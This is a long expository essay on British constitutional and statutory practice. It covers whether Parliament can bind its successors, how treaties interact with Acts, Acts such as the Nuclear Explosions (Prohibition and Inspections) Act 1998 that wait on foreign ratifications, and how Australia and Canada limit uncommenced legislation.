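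The day after the third defeat, the government introduced a bill that set an election for 12 December 2019 and deemed that date a polling day under the 2011 Act, without otherwise changing that Act. The bill needed only a majority of those voting, because the two-thirds rule applied to motions. The Commons passed it by 438 to 20, and the Lords agreed the next day without a vote, according to Wikipedia's *Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019*.

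The Commons vote happened to exceed the old target of 434. By then Labour had changed its mind about an election, so a fourth motion might have succeeded too. A bill also let MPs fix the date, whereas under the Act the Prime Minister recommended it, and many MPs did not trust Johnson to choose it.

Full repeal of the Fixed-term Parliaments Act took longer. Both main parties had promised it in their 2019 manifestos, according to a ministerial statement that the Conservative MP Julian Lewis reprints in *Cabinet Office* (2022). The Lords tried to keep a Commons vote before any dissolution, but gave way without a division when MPs refused (UK Parliament's *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Bill awaits Royal Assent*). Section 1 of the *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* reads in full: "The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 is repealed." The 2022 Act needed no special majority and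 came into force when it received Royal Assent on 24 March 2022.

The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 could not stop a Parliament that wanted an election from having one. But for eight weeks in 2019, while the government lacked the votes to change the law, it denied an election to a Prime Minister who could previously have had one on request. The common judgement that the Act failed is therefore a little harsh.

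### The European Union Act 2011

The European Union Act 2011 was meant to stop later governments from handing powers to the European Union without asking voters. If ministers agreed to a treaty change that transferred powers, or gave up a British veto in certain areas, they needed both an Act of Parliament and a referendum. Ministers called this the referendum lock.

The House of Commons European Scrutiny Committee (2010) regarded the lock as an attempt to bind future Parliaments and found no clear evidence that one Parliament had authority to do so. Mike Gordon, a constitutional lawyer, was more sympathetic, arguing that the bill would make a referendum a necessary part of the legislative process for approving such transfers. If the manner and form theory is right, a court might have refused to recognise an Act that approved a transfer without a referendum.

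The Commons debated this argument on 11 July 2011, after the Lords had amended the bill so that the lock would lapse at the end of each Parliament unless the new one voted to revive it. Wayne David, speaking for Labour, supported the amendment on the principle that no Parliament can bind its successor. Parallel Parliament's *European Union Bill* (2011) records him quoting Vernon Bogdanor, a constitutional historian, who thought the bill was inconsistent with sovereignty because it sought "to bind a future government".

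A Conservative supporter of the bill replied that David had confused governments with Parliaments. Every Act binds future governments, he said, unless they can get a majority to change it (Parallel Parliament's *European Union Bill Debate* (2011)). David conceded that, strictly speaking, later Parliaments could change the law, but he thought the bill went against the spirit of the principle, since most of its effect would come after the next election. The Lords Constitution Committee had similarly observed in March that the government did not intend to use the referendum provisions during that Parliament (UK Parliament's *Committee reports that EU Bill could pose significant challenge to UK Constitution* (2011)).

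The supporter was right about the law, and the lock went into the Act without the Lords' amendment. No government ever held a referendum under the lock. The 2016 vote on leaving the EU took place under a separate Act of 2015, because the lock applied only to giving the EU more power.

Parliament then repealed the lock in the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, which passed its third reading in the Commons by 324 votes to 295. The repeal didn't require a referendum, but it did require commencement regulations, which ministers made within weeks of Royal Assent.

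### Raising the price of a change

An Act that cannot bind later Parliaments may still influence them. Ekins argues that Parliament entrenches its choices by changing the circumstances in which its successors act. For example, Parliament was for decades legally free to defy European law but had strong diplomatic and economic reasons not to.

Some Acts are passed mainly to make a political commitment. Since 2016 the Scotland Act has declared that the Scottish Parliament is permanent and is not to be abolished without a referendum in Scotland. Ekins regards this as a political and constitutional commitment that does not legally bind Westminster. He says an Act abolishing the Scottish Parliament without a referendum would be valid but unconstitutional. The declaration gives opponents of abolition a promise to cite, and a government that pursued abolition without a referendum would have to break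 that promise in public.

Lord Kerr, a former head of the diplomatic service, expected the referendum lock to work in a similar way. He predicted that a British negotiator in Brussels who was inclined to agree to something would hear from London, "Don't be silly. That would trigger a referendum." A Conservative MP answered that a government would say this only if it expected to lose the vote, and the lock was meant to deter agreement in those cases.

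It is hard to tell whether the lock deterred anyone. The absence of referendums under it is consistent with Kerr's prediction, but the coalition had already promised not to transfer powers during that Parliament, and by 2016 the country had voted to leave. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act is a reason to doubt that such Acts restrain later governments, because within eight years both main parties thought that repealing it would win them votes.

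### What binds a government

Ministers who disagree with an Act cannot suspend it. The Stuart kings claimed a power to suspend laws, and the Bill of Rights of 1688 abolished it. A new government must therefore obey every Act in force, including those its members voted against, until Parliament changes the law.

In practice this restrains a weak government much more than a strong one. Ministers with a reliable majority can usually get a repeal through the Commons, and if the Lords refuse, the Parliament Acts normally limit the delay to about a year. When David told the House that Parliament would decide whether to revive the referendum lock, the Conservative MP William Cash asked whether he was maintaining a "fiction", since governments direct most decisions through the whips. Even with a large majority, though, repeal can take time. Johnson and the opposition both promised to repeal the Fixed-term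 Parliaments Act at the December 2019 election, which Johnson won with a majority of 80, and the repeal took 27 months.

The duties in an uncommenced Act, by contrast, are not in force, so a new government that dislikes the Act can leave it uncommenced. Ministers may not give up the power to commence it, as Howard tried to do, but they can leave that power unused without a bill, a vote or an announcement. A government that likes the Act can bring it into force without going back to Parliament, unless the commencement clause requires a vote. Either way, the ministers in office at the time decide, whatever the Parliament that passed the Act hoped for.

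Ian Swales, a Liberal Democrat, made much the same point about the Lords' amendment in 2011. He said a future Parliament could always repeal the lock, but if the lock lapsed at each election, the choice would pass to the next government. David objected that Parliament would hold the vote. Swales had the stronger argument, because governments control most of the Commons timetable. A government that disliked the lock could have let it lapse by not scheduling the vote to revive it. To repeal a lock still in force, it would have had to introduce a bill and defend it.

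### Old Acts do not lapse

An Act of the Westminster Parliament does not expire through disuse. Some legal systems have a doctrine of desuetude, under which a law can lose its force if it goes unused for long enough. Scots law applies it to Acts that the Scottish Parliament passed before 1707, but requires a settled practice contrary to the Act as well as the passage of time. English law has no such rule for statutes.

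Prosecutors have sometimes used Acts that had gone unused for decades. In February 2023 a man who had broken into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act 1842. The previous conviction under the Act was in 1981, but the long gap was no defence.

The same is true of provisions that have never been brought into force. If Parliament wants an Act to end on a particular date, it has to put that date in the Act or pass another Act to end it.

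### What a treaty adds

Ministers negotiate and ratify treaties under the royal prerogative. Once a treaty is in force, Britain owes its obligations to the other states, even after a change of government. Within Britain, though, a treaty does not by itself create offences, give anyone enforceable rights or amend an Act. Parliament has to legislate for that. Lawyers call this system dualist because it treats international and domestic law as separate.

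Britain ratified the European Convention on Human Rights in 1951, but people could not rely on Convention rights directly in British courts until the Human Rights Act 1998 came into force in October 2000. European Community law also took effect in Britain through an Act of Parliament, the European Communities Act 1972. In its notes to the bill that became the European Union Act 2011, the government said that EU law was enforceable "only because domestic legislation" provided for it. The blog Head of Legal therefore called a clause restating this principle "utterly pointless".

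Parliament can also pass an Act that conflicts with a treaty. Judges try to read an unclear Act so that it fits Britain's international obligations, but they apply the Act if its words are plain. In 1906 a Scottish court upheld the conviction of a foreign trawler captain for fishing in the Moray Firth, although he argued that international law put those waters outside British jurisdiction. Lord Dunedin said that an Act passed by both Houses and assented to by the King was "supreme". Other states may still hold Britain responsible if an Act breaches international law.

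Ministers can usually withdraw from a treaty under the same prerogative, if its terms allow, but an Act in force can remove that power. In the *Miller* case of 2017, a majority of the Supreme Court ruled that ministers could not give notice of leaving the EU without an Act, because leaving would remove a source of law and rights that the 1972 Act had brought into British law. Parliament passed one within two months. Ekins thinks the ruling was wrong, because he reads the 1972 Act as giving effect to whatever obligations Britain had under the treaties at any time, without committing the country to having any.

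## Which British Acts have waited for other countries to act?

The clearest example is the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998, which would make it a crime to set off a nuclear explosion. Parliament passed it so that Britain could join a worldwide treaty against nuclear testing. The treaty has not taken effect because nine countries still have to ratify it, and no minister has brought the Act into force.

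Clear cases like this are few, and the government publishes no list of provisions that depend on foreign governments. Ten Acts give some idea of the range. In each, a treaty or a foreign law affected when the Act started or how far it reached. These Acts can show how such conditions work, but they are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often the conditions fail.

Some Acts have been held up by Britain's own delay rather than by other countries. A minister listed the Geneva Conventions (Amendment) Act 1995 as not in force in November 1995, although the two agreements on the laws of war to which it gave effect had bound other countries since 1978.

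### A commencement clause that does not mention the treaty

Section 1 of the *Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998* would punish anyone who knowingly causes "a nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It exempts nuclear weapons used in an armed conflict. The offence would apply to anyone in the United Kingdom and to British nationals and companies abroad. Other sections would let international inspectors enter British sites to look for evidence of a test.

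Under section 15(1), the Act comes into force "on such day as the Secretary of State may appoint". The subsection does not mention the treaty or other countries, so a minister could lawfully have started the Act soon after it received Royal Assent on 18 March 1998. It also lacks the usual permission to appoint different days for different provisions, so a minister would probably have to start the whole Act at once. That would do little harm, because there would be no inspections for the inspection sections to cover until the treaty came into force.

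The official statute website marks even section 15 as prospective (not yet in force), but section 13 of the Interpretation Act 1978 would still let a minister use the power in section 15 to bring the Act into force.

Ministers seem to be waiting for the treaty, although this is an inference. According to Hansard, Lord McIntosh told the Lords on 2 July 1997 that some Acts could not be implemented until countries had ratified a convention. Baroness Symons, a Foreign Office minister, introduced the test-ban bill there three weeks later, and Tony Lloyd introduced it in the Commons that November. Neither said in those debates when the Act would start.

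The bill's stated purpose was to enable Britain to ratify the treaty, and passing it was enough. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1998) records that Britain and France ratified on 6 April, the first states with declared nuclear weapons to do so. That was 19 days after Royal Assent. Official notes to a British statement on ratification, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, described the Act as the framework for inspections and prosecutions "under the terms of the Treaty". Britain's treaty duty to prohibit nuclear explosions would begin only when the treaty took effect, so the government could ratify before bringing the Act into force.

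### How nine countries hold up the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, comes into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states all took part in the final negotiations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had identified each as having some nuclear capacity, civil or military.

According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified the test ban treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. Russia ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023. By the end of August 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, but only 35 of them were among the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect.

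Several members of both Houses saw the danger before the bill passed. In the Lords debate of 24 July 1997 (Hansard, 1997), Lord Thomson of Monifieth called the starting rule "far too rigid". Lord Jenkins of Putney, a veteran campaigner against nuclear weapons, objected that treaties normally start once a certain number of states have ratified, without specifying which ones. Naming the states, he said, gave each one "the power to nullify the desired effect of the Bill".

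Britain had helped to create this rule. In the Commons debate of 6 November, recorded in Hansard (1997), the Conservative MP Michael Fabricant read out a Commons Library briefing on its origins. In May 1996 the chairman of the talks had proposed a solution "based on a British idea" that required all eight states that had nuclear weapons, or were close to having them, to ratify. The treaty would use a longer list of states to avoid singling out the eight. The Foreign & Commonwealth Office recorded that seven of the eight would accept a requirement that all eight ratify, but that India reacted strongly against it.

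All 44 countries had to ratify because a test ban that started without the countries able to test would mostly bind countries that were never going to test. A nuclear power might also refuse to stop testing while a rival kept improving its weapons. Lloyd told the Commons that the rule was needed because only a global treaty could move the whole world forward. But the rule gave a veto to governments that did not want the treaty, such as India, which had voted against its adoption.

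Ministers were nevertheless hopeful. Symons said she understood that the United States would begin ratification "very soon", and saw no reason why North Korea should not sign and ratify in due course. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, within weeks of Britain's ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999. North Korea carried out the first of its six tests in 2006.

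Some of the missing states also tied their decisions to one another's. By April 1998 Pakistan had said it would act only if India did, much as the churches waited for each other over Easter. Russia said it withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States, which had signed but never ratified. Progress towards a condition that every named country must meet can therefore be reversed. Six of the 44 had ratified when Britain issued its statement in 1998. The number later reached 36, then fell to 35 when Russia withdrew.

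The negotiators planned for delay. If the treaty had not come into force after three years, the countries that had ratified it could ask for a conference on how to speed things up. The fourteenth such conference met in New York in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty to come into force. In a declaration that year, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, governments regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states still to sign or ratify. Governments could urge those states to act, but could not bring the treaty into force without them. They also cannot use the treaty's amendment procedure to change this requirement, because that procedure is available only once the treaty is in force.

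To get round the problem, Jenkins had suggested in 1997 that Britain could declare that it regarded the treaty as in force for itself, and that other countries could join it. Symons did not address this suggestion in her reply. She answered the general worry about India by saying that the treaty would establish a moral and political norm against testing, and that the monitoring system would operate even if the treaty never came into force.

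She was largely right about both. The CTBTO reports that the network had 293 certified monitoring stations out of a planned 321 by the end of 2025. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 of them in the past three decades. The treaty is only part of the reason, since the Cold War had ended and the major powers had learned to check their warheads with computers and small experiments. The norm against testing is also under strain, as the United States and Russia both threatened to resume tests in late 2025.

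### What British law prohibits today

No part of the 1998 Act is in force, but setting off a nuclear weapon in Britain is already a specific crime. Parliament passed the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 after the attacks of 11 September. Section 47 makes it an offence, also punishable by life imprisonment, to knowingly cause a nuclear weapon explosion, or to make or possess such a weapon. The section did not have to wait for any other country to act, and it was in force before the end of 2001.

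The two Acts differ most in how they treat the government. The Secretary of State can authorise conduct that section 47 would otherwise forbid, a power that a country with nuclear weapons needs. The 1998 Act contains no power to authorise a test, and under section 14 it binds the Crown. The Crown could not be prosecuted, but a court could declare a government test unlawful. Officials and service personnel could commit the offence like anyone else.

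The 1998 Act's prohibition, which would stop ministers from authorising a nuclear test, is not in force, although the one Parliament later enacted against terrorists is. The 1998 Act would therefore not prevent a British government from resuming testing unless it had already been brought into force. The government would still face political and diplomatic obstacles, as well as Britain's duty under international law not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it has ratified. David Heath, a Liberal Democrat, raised this duty in the Commons debate. Britain has not tested a nuclear weapon since November 1991.

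The 1998 Act is also out of date. Section 12, which the official site still marked as prospective in August 2026, would add the new offence to three 1950s Acts on military discipline that Parliament has since replaced with the Armed Forces Act 2006. In 2001 Parliament also provided for extending the 1998 Act's powers to seize evidence, although those powers had never been in force. These provisions would have to be sorted out before the Act could work as Parliament intended.

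### Two treaties that never started

The test-ban treaty may still start one day. Parliament has also legislated for treaties that other countries gave up on.

In 1975 the nine members of the European Community signed the Community Patent Convention, which would have created a single patent valid in all of them. Sections 86 and 87 of the Patents Act 1977 would have given it effect in Britain. Like most of the Act, they were to start on a day that the Secretary of State chose. Most of the Act started in June 1978, but these sections depended on the Convention, which every signatory had to ratify. Denmark and Ireland had constitutional difficulties with it. The member states, by then twelve, tried to rescue the scheme with a new agreement in 1989, which also failed. Parliament repealed the two sections in the Patents Act 2004.

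The Convention still influenced British law. Section 60 of the 1977 Act adopted the substance of its common rules on what counts as infringing a patent and applied them to ordinary British patents. Section 130(7) declares that section 60 and several other sections are meant to have, as nearly as practicable, the same effect as the corresponding European rules. Parliament could improve its own definition of infringement without the agreement of eight other countries, which was needed only for the shared patent.

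The Antarctic Minerals Act 1989 was meant to give effect to a 1988 convention that would have allowed mining in Antarctica under international control. Sixteen countries had to ratify the convention, and in practice it could not work without the countries that claimed territory there. In May 1989 Australia, which has the largest claim, announced that it would not sign, and France also turned against the plan. Parliament still passed the Act that July.

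By 1991 the Antarctic Treaty countries had agreed to ban mining instead, and Parliament passed another Act in 1994 to implement the ban. Hansard still listed the 1989 Act among those not in force in November 1995. Bringing it into force would have set up a licensing system for an activity that Britain had agreed to prohibit. Because ministers had an open power to choose when the Act began, they avoided the hurried repeal that a fixed start date would have required.

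### Acts that started before, with or after their treaties

Other open powers worked much as their drafters presumably hoped. The Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971 updated the rules on a shipowner's liability for lost or damaged cargo to match an international protocol of 1968. The protocol needed ten ratifications to come into force, five of them from countries with large merchant fleets. The protocol and the Act both came into force on 23 June 1977, the Act under an Order in Council. The delay made sense because cargo crosses between legal systems and a shipowner needs to know which country's limits apply.

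Ministers brought the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 into force without waiting for other countries. The Act prohibits the use, production and possession of chemical weapons, and Parliament passed it to carry out a convention that would take effect 180 days after any 65 countries had ratified it. The Act came into force in September 1996, before either the United States or Russia had ratified the convention. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify at the end of October, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997. Britain had by then enforced the ban for seven months before the convention bound any country.

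The chemical weapons Act is the closest comparison with the 1998 Act. Both created crimes punishable by life imprisonment and provided for international inspectors. Both also let a minister set the commencement date, with no reference to other countries. The government had destroyed Britain's chemical weapons decades earlier, so it gave up nothing by acting first. Britain still has nuclear weapons, and ministers may prefer to keep the legal option of testing them while other powers have it, although none gave that reason in the 1997 debates. The simpler explanation for the difference is that the chemical weapons treaty was clearly about to enter into force and the test-ban treaty was not.

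The Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983, by contrast, came into force years after the convention it was passed for. That convention, on protecting nuclear material from theft, needed 21 ratifications and took effect in February 1987. The *Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983 (Commencement) Order 1991* brought the Act into force on 2 October 1991, more than eight years after Royal Assent. The Order gives no reason for the delay. The most likely reason is that members of the European Atomic Energy Community wanted to join the convention together, since Britain and several other members ratified it on the same day that September.

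| Act | Ratifications the treaty needed | Treaty started | Act started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriage of Goods by Sea Act 1971 | Any ten, five with large fleets | June 1977 | June 1977 |
| Patents Act 1977, sections 86 and 87 | All nine signatories | Never | Never; repealed 2004 |
| Nuclear Material (Offences) Act 1983 | Any 21 | February 1987 | October 1991 |
| Antarctic Minerals Act 1989 | Sixteen, in practice including the territorial claimants | Never | Not in force by November 1995 |
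| Chemical Weapons Act 1996 | Any 65 | April 1997 | September 1996 |
| Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act 1998 | 44 named states | Not yet | Not yet |

The six treaties fit Jenkins's point about naming states well. All three that required a set number of countries to join, without naming them, came into force, while the three that depended on particular countries did not. Six cases cannot prove a rule, and the treaties cover different subjects. A country loses little by agreeing on liability for cargo, whereas a nuclear power that accepts a test ban gives up a way of developing weapons. Negotiators are also more likely to insist on particular countries when the treaty would be worthless without them, so the most difficult treaties tend to have the strictest rules for coming into force.

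In all six cases ministers decided when to bring the British provisions into force, and none of the clauses required them to wait for the treaty. They published the date in a statutory instrument when they acted, but had nothing to publish until then. A reader of the 1998 Act can find out that it is not yet in force, but not which countries ministers are waiting for or whether they would bring it into force if only one were missing.

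### Orders for one country at a time

Parliament can also put the foreign condition into the Act and let ministers apply it to each country separately, as it did in the Foreign Judgments (Reciprocal Enforcement) Act 1933. If a French court ordered a company with money in London to pay a debt, the creditor could use the Act to register the judgment in an English court and enforce it there without suing again.

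This benefit applies only to countries named in an Order in Council. The Crown, in practice the government, must first be satisfied that the other country will give "substantial reciprocity of treatment" to British judgments. Orders for France and Belgium followed in 1936, after Britain had negotiated a convention with each. Later Orders covered India and Pakistan in 1958, Israel in 1971 and Australia in 1994, among others. No Order has ever covered the United States, so a creditor with an American judgment normally has to bring a fresh claim in Britain. American reluctance has not stopped creditors from enforcing judgments from countries that have Orders, such as Australia.

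Under the Act, ministers judge whether reciprocity is good enough, and the other country's law doesn't have to be identical. The test resembles the one for postal voting in Northern Ireland in the Representation of the People Act 1985, except that ministers have to be satisfied about foreign courts. An Order names the qualifying country and the courts it covers. The government can revoke an Order, and section 9 also allows it to bar judgments from a country that treats British ones much less favourably.

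The Deep Sea Mining (Temporary Provisions) Act 1981 used the same method alongside a ban on British companies and nationals mining the deep seabed without a licence. Governments were still negotiating a treaty on the law of the sea, and several Western countries wanted to avoid issuing rival licences for the same area of seabed in the meantime. The Act therefore let ministers use Orders in Council to designate "reciprocating countries", whose laws had similar aims and effects. They designated several, including the United States, France and West Germany. Britain then recognised those countries' licences and would not license anyone else for the same area.

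Britain recognised other countries' licences on a reciprocal basis, but its ban on unlicensed mining by British companies would have applied even if no other country had passed a similar law. The arrangement was meant to be temporary. The general treaty came into force in November 1994, and Britain joined it in 1997. The Deep Sea Mining Act 2014 then adapted the British licensing system to the treaty and removed "Temporary Provisions" from the title of the 1981 Act.

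This method suits benefits that two countries can exchange, such as enforcing each other's judgments, because Britain can recognise an Australian judgment without recognising an American one. A ban is harder to apply country by country. Britain could not sensibly forbid a nuclear test in relation to France and permit it in relation to Russia. Before bringing a ban into force, ministers would have to decide which countries mattered and treat the condition as met or not met for all of them together.

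### Start dates that follow a treaty

Parliament can remove most of the minister's choice over when an Act takes effect by tying that date to a treaty. The Carriage by Air Act 1932 gave the Warsaw Convention's rules on airline liability the force of law from the day the Convention came into force for Britain, as certified by the King in an Order in Council. Ministers still had to arrange the Order, but the treaty determined the date. Britain became bound in May 1933, ten months after the Act passed.

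Certification is not fully automatic, since a government could in theory neglect to certify. Ministers also kept the larger choice of whether and when to ratify the Convention, which could not come into force for Britain until they did. But the Order gave passengers and airlines one published date, so they did not have to follow the exchange of documents between foreign ministries.

Some provisions of the European Communities Act 1972 needed neither certification nor a ministerial commencement order to take effect. The Act repealed various older British laws from the "entry date", which it defined as the date on which the United Kingdom became a member of the Communities. That date was easy to identify because the treaty of accession set it as 1 January 1973, provided that the existing and new members had ratified by then.

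That treaty also allowed for an applicant dropping out. Denmark, Ireland, Norway and the United Kingdom had all signed it. Under Article 2, it would still take effect for the applicants that ratified in time, and the Communities would make any necessary adjustments. Norwegians voted against joining in September 1972. The other three countries joined on 1 January 1973 as planned, and the British provisions took effect that day.

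The test-ban treaty has no provision for a missing state. If Parliament had tied the 1998 Act to the treaty's start date, ministers could not have been blamed for the delay, but the Act would still depend on the same nine countries, and ministers would have had no power to bring it into force before those countries acted.

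## What stops an Act from lying uncommenced indefinitely?

No general rule of British law stops an Act from lying uncommenced indefinitely. Ministers must keep a commencement power under review, but a court will not order them to use it. Parliament can set a limit itself, as other Westminster-style parliaments have done in two main ways. Australian Acts that let ministers choose the start date now usually also set a default date, on which the Act starts if ministers have not acted. Canada repeals provisions that ministers have not brought into force after about ten years, unless a House of Parliament votes to keep them.

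If a minister does nothing, a default commencement date brings an Act into force, whereas automatic repeal removes it. When an Act depends on other countries, either could happen before those countries are ready to act.

### A deadline for the minister

In 1995 the Law Lords said that Parliament knows how to hold a minister to a date, and gave section 5(2) of the Domestic Violence and Matrimonial Proceedings Act 1976 as an example. That section let the Lord Chancellor choose when the Act would start, but required him to make an order starting any provision still not in force on 1 April 1977.

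The Act came into force on 1 June 1977, two months after the deadline. The wording seems to allow this, since it fixed when the Lord Chancellor had to make the order, not when the order had to take effect.

A deadline of this kind still depends on a minister's signature. If the minister missed the deadline, somebody would have to go to court, though they would have a much better case than the unions had against Michael Howard. An Act that names its own start date avoids that problem, but then only Parliament can change the date if preparations run late.

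### Australia's default start dates

In Australia, ministers usually bring an Act into force by proclamation, a formal announcement the Governor-General makes on their advice. The commencement clause typically gives them six or twelve months after assent to fix a day, and if they don't, the Act starts automatically. Drafters call this kind of clause a Macklin clause, after Senator Michael Macklin.

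The clauses followed years of complaints in the Australian Senate. In 1980, according to Lynch's *Legislation by proclamation*, people there noticed that provisions letting ministers choose the commencement date were replacing fixed dates. In 1982 the Senate's President asked the government to notify Parliament when it brought an Act into force, and the first notice arrived in December 1983.

Notices did nothing about Acts that had not commenced. In October 1986 a Senate committee complained about two of them, including one to pay authors whose books were in public libraries. The government had the Act passed on the Senate's last sitting day of 1985, telling senators that the bill was urgent and that they could not amend it because the other House had already adjourned for the year. The department later planned to commence the Act in July 1987, more than eighteen months after assent. The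 committee called such delays a "complete derogation of responsibility".

Commencement clauses became front-page news in Australia in September 1987. The government had just fought an election over a bill for a national identity card, the Australia Card, when a retired public servant pointed out that the scheme could start only through regulations, which the Senate could disallow. The government conceded the point. Some people concluded that it should have used a proclamation, which the Senate could not disallow, but Lynch thought proclamations already gave ministers too much freedom.

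Lynch was even more troubled by a 1988 Act imposing a levy on laying chickens. Ministers could not bring it into force before a date recommended by the Australian Council of Egg Producers. She found it "terrifying" that an outside body should have such power without answering to Parliament. The power was close to the veto that Lord Hugh Cecil had wanted for the churches sixty years earlier.

Sonja Zivak, who drafts legislation in Western Australia, later compared the commencement clauses of the Acts that four national parliaments passed in 2018. Her comparison appeared in the Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel's *The Loophole* in 2020.

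| Country | Acts passed in 2018 | Acts leaving a start date to ministers | Usual or general limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 170 | 35, in whole or part | Starts after six or twelve months |
| New Zealand | 61 | 3, counting whole Acts only | Often a default date |
| Canada | 31 | About a third | Repeal after about ten years |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 19, in whole or part | None |

More than half of the British Acts left at least one start date to ministers, compared with about a fifth of the Australian ones. Zivak concludes that the Australian Parliament has "all but done away with uncommenced legislation". Her survey supports this only indirectly, because it covers how Acts were drafted in a single year and not what happened to them afterwards. But the conclusion follows from the clauses themselves, since normally only another Act can keep an Act with a default date out of force beyond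 that date.

With a default date, a government that dislikes the Act therefore has to get a repeal or postponement through Parliament before that date, whereas a British minister can leave the commencement power unused. Some Australian laws, however, let ministers postpone the deadline for a reasonable period, such as a year.

Default dates also stop ministers from permanently holding back the parts of an Act that don't suit them. In 1970, Canada's Supreme Court considered a case in which ministers had started new rules on breath tests for drivers but not the provisions entitling an accused driver to a specimen of the same breath. A narrow majority allowed this because the Act let ministers start "any of the provisions" separately. With a default date, the safeguard would eventually have started too. Zivak suggests going further and tying important safeguards to the powers they limit, so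 that neither can start without the other.

New Zealand moved in the same direction after some Acts from the 1970s to the 1990s took a very long time to come into force. In 1996 a parliamentary committee said that leaving the date to ministers should be "rare and exceptional". The government agreed that fixed dates were preferable and that ministers should justify any departure from them, but would not promise a default date in every bill. Many Acts now have a default date anyway, including the 2013 Act that opened marriage to same-sex couples. For the rest, the drafting office publishes an annual list with each department's reasons for the delay. The 2019 list had 26 Acts.

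South Australia's general law on interpreting Acts contains a default commencement rule, which can apply even when an individual Act has no default date. Zivak would prefer a date in each Act, where readers will find it. Either approach can bring an Act into force, but the Act may still have no effect if it depends on regulations that nobody has made, as happened in the case of the Scottish psychiatric patients.

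### Canada's automatic repeal

Canada's rule began in 2001, when a constituent asked Senator Tommy Banks why an Act creating an institute for heritage languages had never come into force, as Senator Pat Duncan recalled in the Senate of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2025). Banks found several such Acts and introduced a bill to repeal them. When a later version reached the Commons, an MP said it would affect two whole Acts and parts of some 57 others (openparliament.ca). The bill passed in 2008 after several attempts. It came into force two years later, on a date set by its own text, so no minister had to commence it.

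Under the *Statutes Repeal Act* (2008), the Minister of Justice must give both Houses a list at the start of each year of every provision that is at least nine years old and for which ministers have yet to fix a start date. Each provision on the list is repealed on 31 December of that year unless it has come into force or either House has voted to keep it. A provision therefore first faces repeal between ten and eleven years after it is enacted. A vote to keep a provision lasts only a year, after which the provision goes back on the list.

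The first list, in 2011, named 45 Acts, according to Zivak. The first notice of repeals followed in February 2012 and covered 32 Acts, some dating back to 1987 (Courthouse Libraries BC's *Statutes Repeal Act (Canada)*). These repeals seem to have cleared much of the backlog. By 2019 the annual list had fallen to 18 Acts.

There have been fewer repeals since then. In December 2024, according to the Senate of Canada's *Statutes Repeal Act* (2024), ministers let provisions of four Acts lapse and asked senators to keep one whole Act and parts of 20 others. A year later they let provisions of seven Acts lapse and asked to keep one whole Act and parts of 19 others. The Senate of Canada agreed to the second request on 9 December 2025, and the Canada Gazette (2026) published the list of repeals in February. Department of Justice Canada's index, *Statutes Repeal Act*, links to every annual report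 but gives no running total.

Provisions that escape repeal once tend to escape it again. Department of Justice Canada's *2026 Annual Report, Statutes Repeal Act* (2026) has 18 entries, 17 of which senators had voted to keep only weeks before. One is a set of labour standards for people who work in Parliament, still not in force after about forty years. Ministers have asked to keep it since 2014, but an official told senators in November 2025 that the government had only recently assessed it for the first time. Senator Scott Tannas called the discussion "Monty Python-esque", according to the Standing Senate Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs' *Evidence* (2025).

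For years the Senate passed these motions without much thought. Tannas recalled that they arrived when senators were looking at their watches before Christmas parties. Since 2023, a Senate committee has questioned officials about each provision, with some effect. In 2024, the transport minister brought three sections into force between the hearing and the vote.

Officials also had to explain the delay to a 2003 Act that would make it easier to change the rules on death benefits for members of the armed forces. In 2024, senators told the official responsible that they hoped not to see him the next year. At the hearing in November 2025, the defence department promised to bring the new rules into force by the end of the year, and did so on 17 December, 22 years after Parliament had passed them. Having to explain the delay in public seems to have made more difference than the yearly threat of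 repeal, which had not been enough while senators approved every request.

Automatic repeal also gives ministers an easy way to drop a law they dislike. Howard needed a new Act to get rid of the 1988 compensation scheme, but a Canadian minister can wait about ten years and then not ask for an extension, as happened with the seven Acts in 2025. Either House can still save the provision, but somebody has to notice it and propose a vote.

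In November 2019 a Western Australian parliamentary committee recommended a similar rule, which would repeal provisions that ministers had not brought into force within ten years. The state government rejected this as too inflexible, but promised to consider something closer to the Canadian system, which allows votes to postpone repeal.

### British proposals for a time limit

In the 1990s, a Lords committee asked for an annual list of uncommenced legislation, with reasons, and Lord Nathan argued for time limits. Britain did not adopt regular reporting, and only a single paper appeared, in 1997.

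Viscount Cranborne, a Conservative peer, introduced a bill in 1999 with a stricter rule, under which any provision that ministers had not brought into force within five years of its Act would cease to have effect. A commission on strengthening Parliament, chaired by Lord Norton, took up the idea in 2000. William Hague had set up the commission as Conservative leader and called its report a road map for a future Conservative government.

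By November 2013 Hague was Foreign Secretary, and Norton asked in the Lords whether the government had lost its sense of direction. The debate, recorded in Hansard, was mostly friendly to him. Norton said the five-year rule would tidy the statute book and have a salutary effect on ministers. Lord Brooke, who had served on the commission, compared it to planning permission, which lapses if it goes unused for too long. Baroness Royall, for Labour, said she would personally favour Cranborne's rule.

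Lord Cormack wanted to go further. He thought that any law not in force by the end of the Parliament that passed it should lapse, and that a committee of both Houses should oversee commencement. Lord Gardiner objected for the government that the lapse rule would make it particularly difficult to legislate towards the end of a Parliament, an effect Cormack called "very good".

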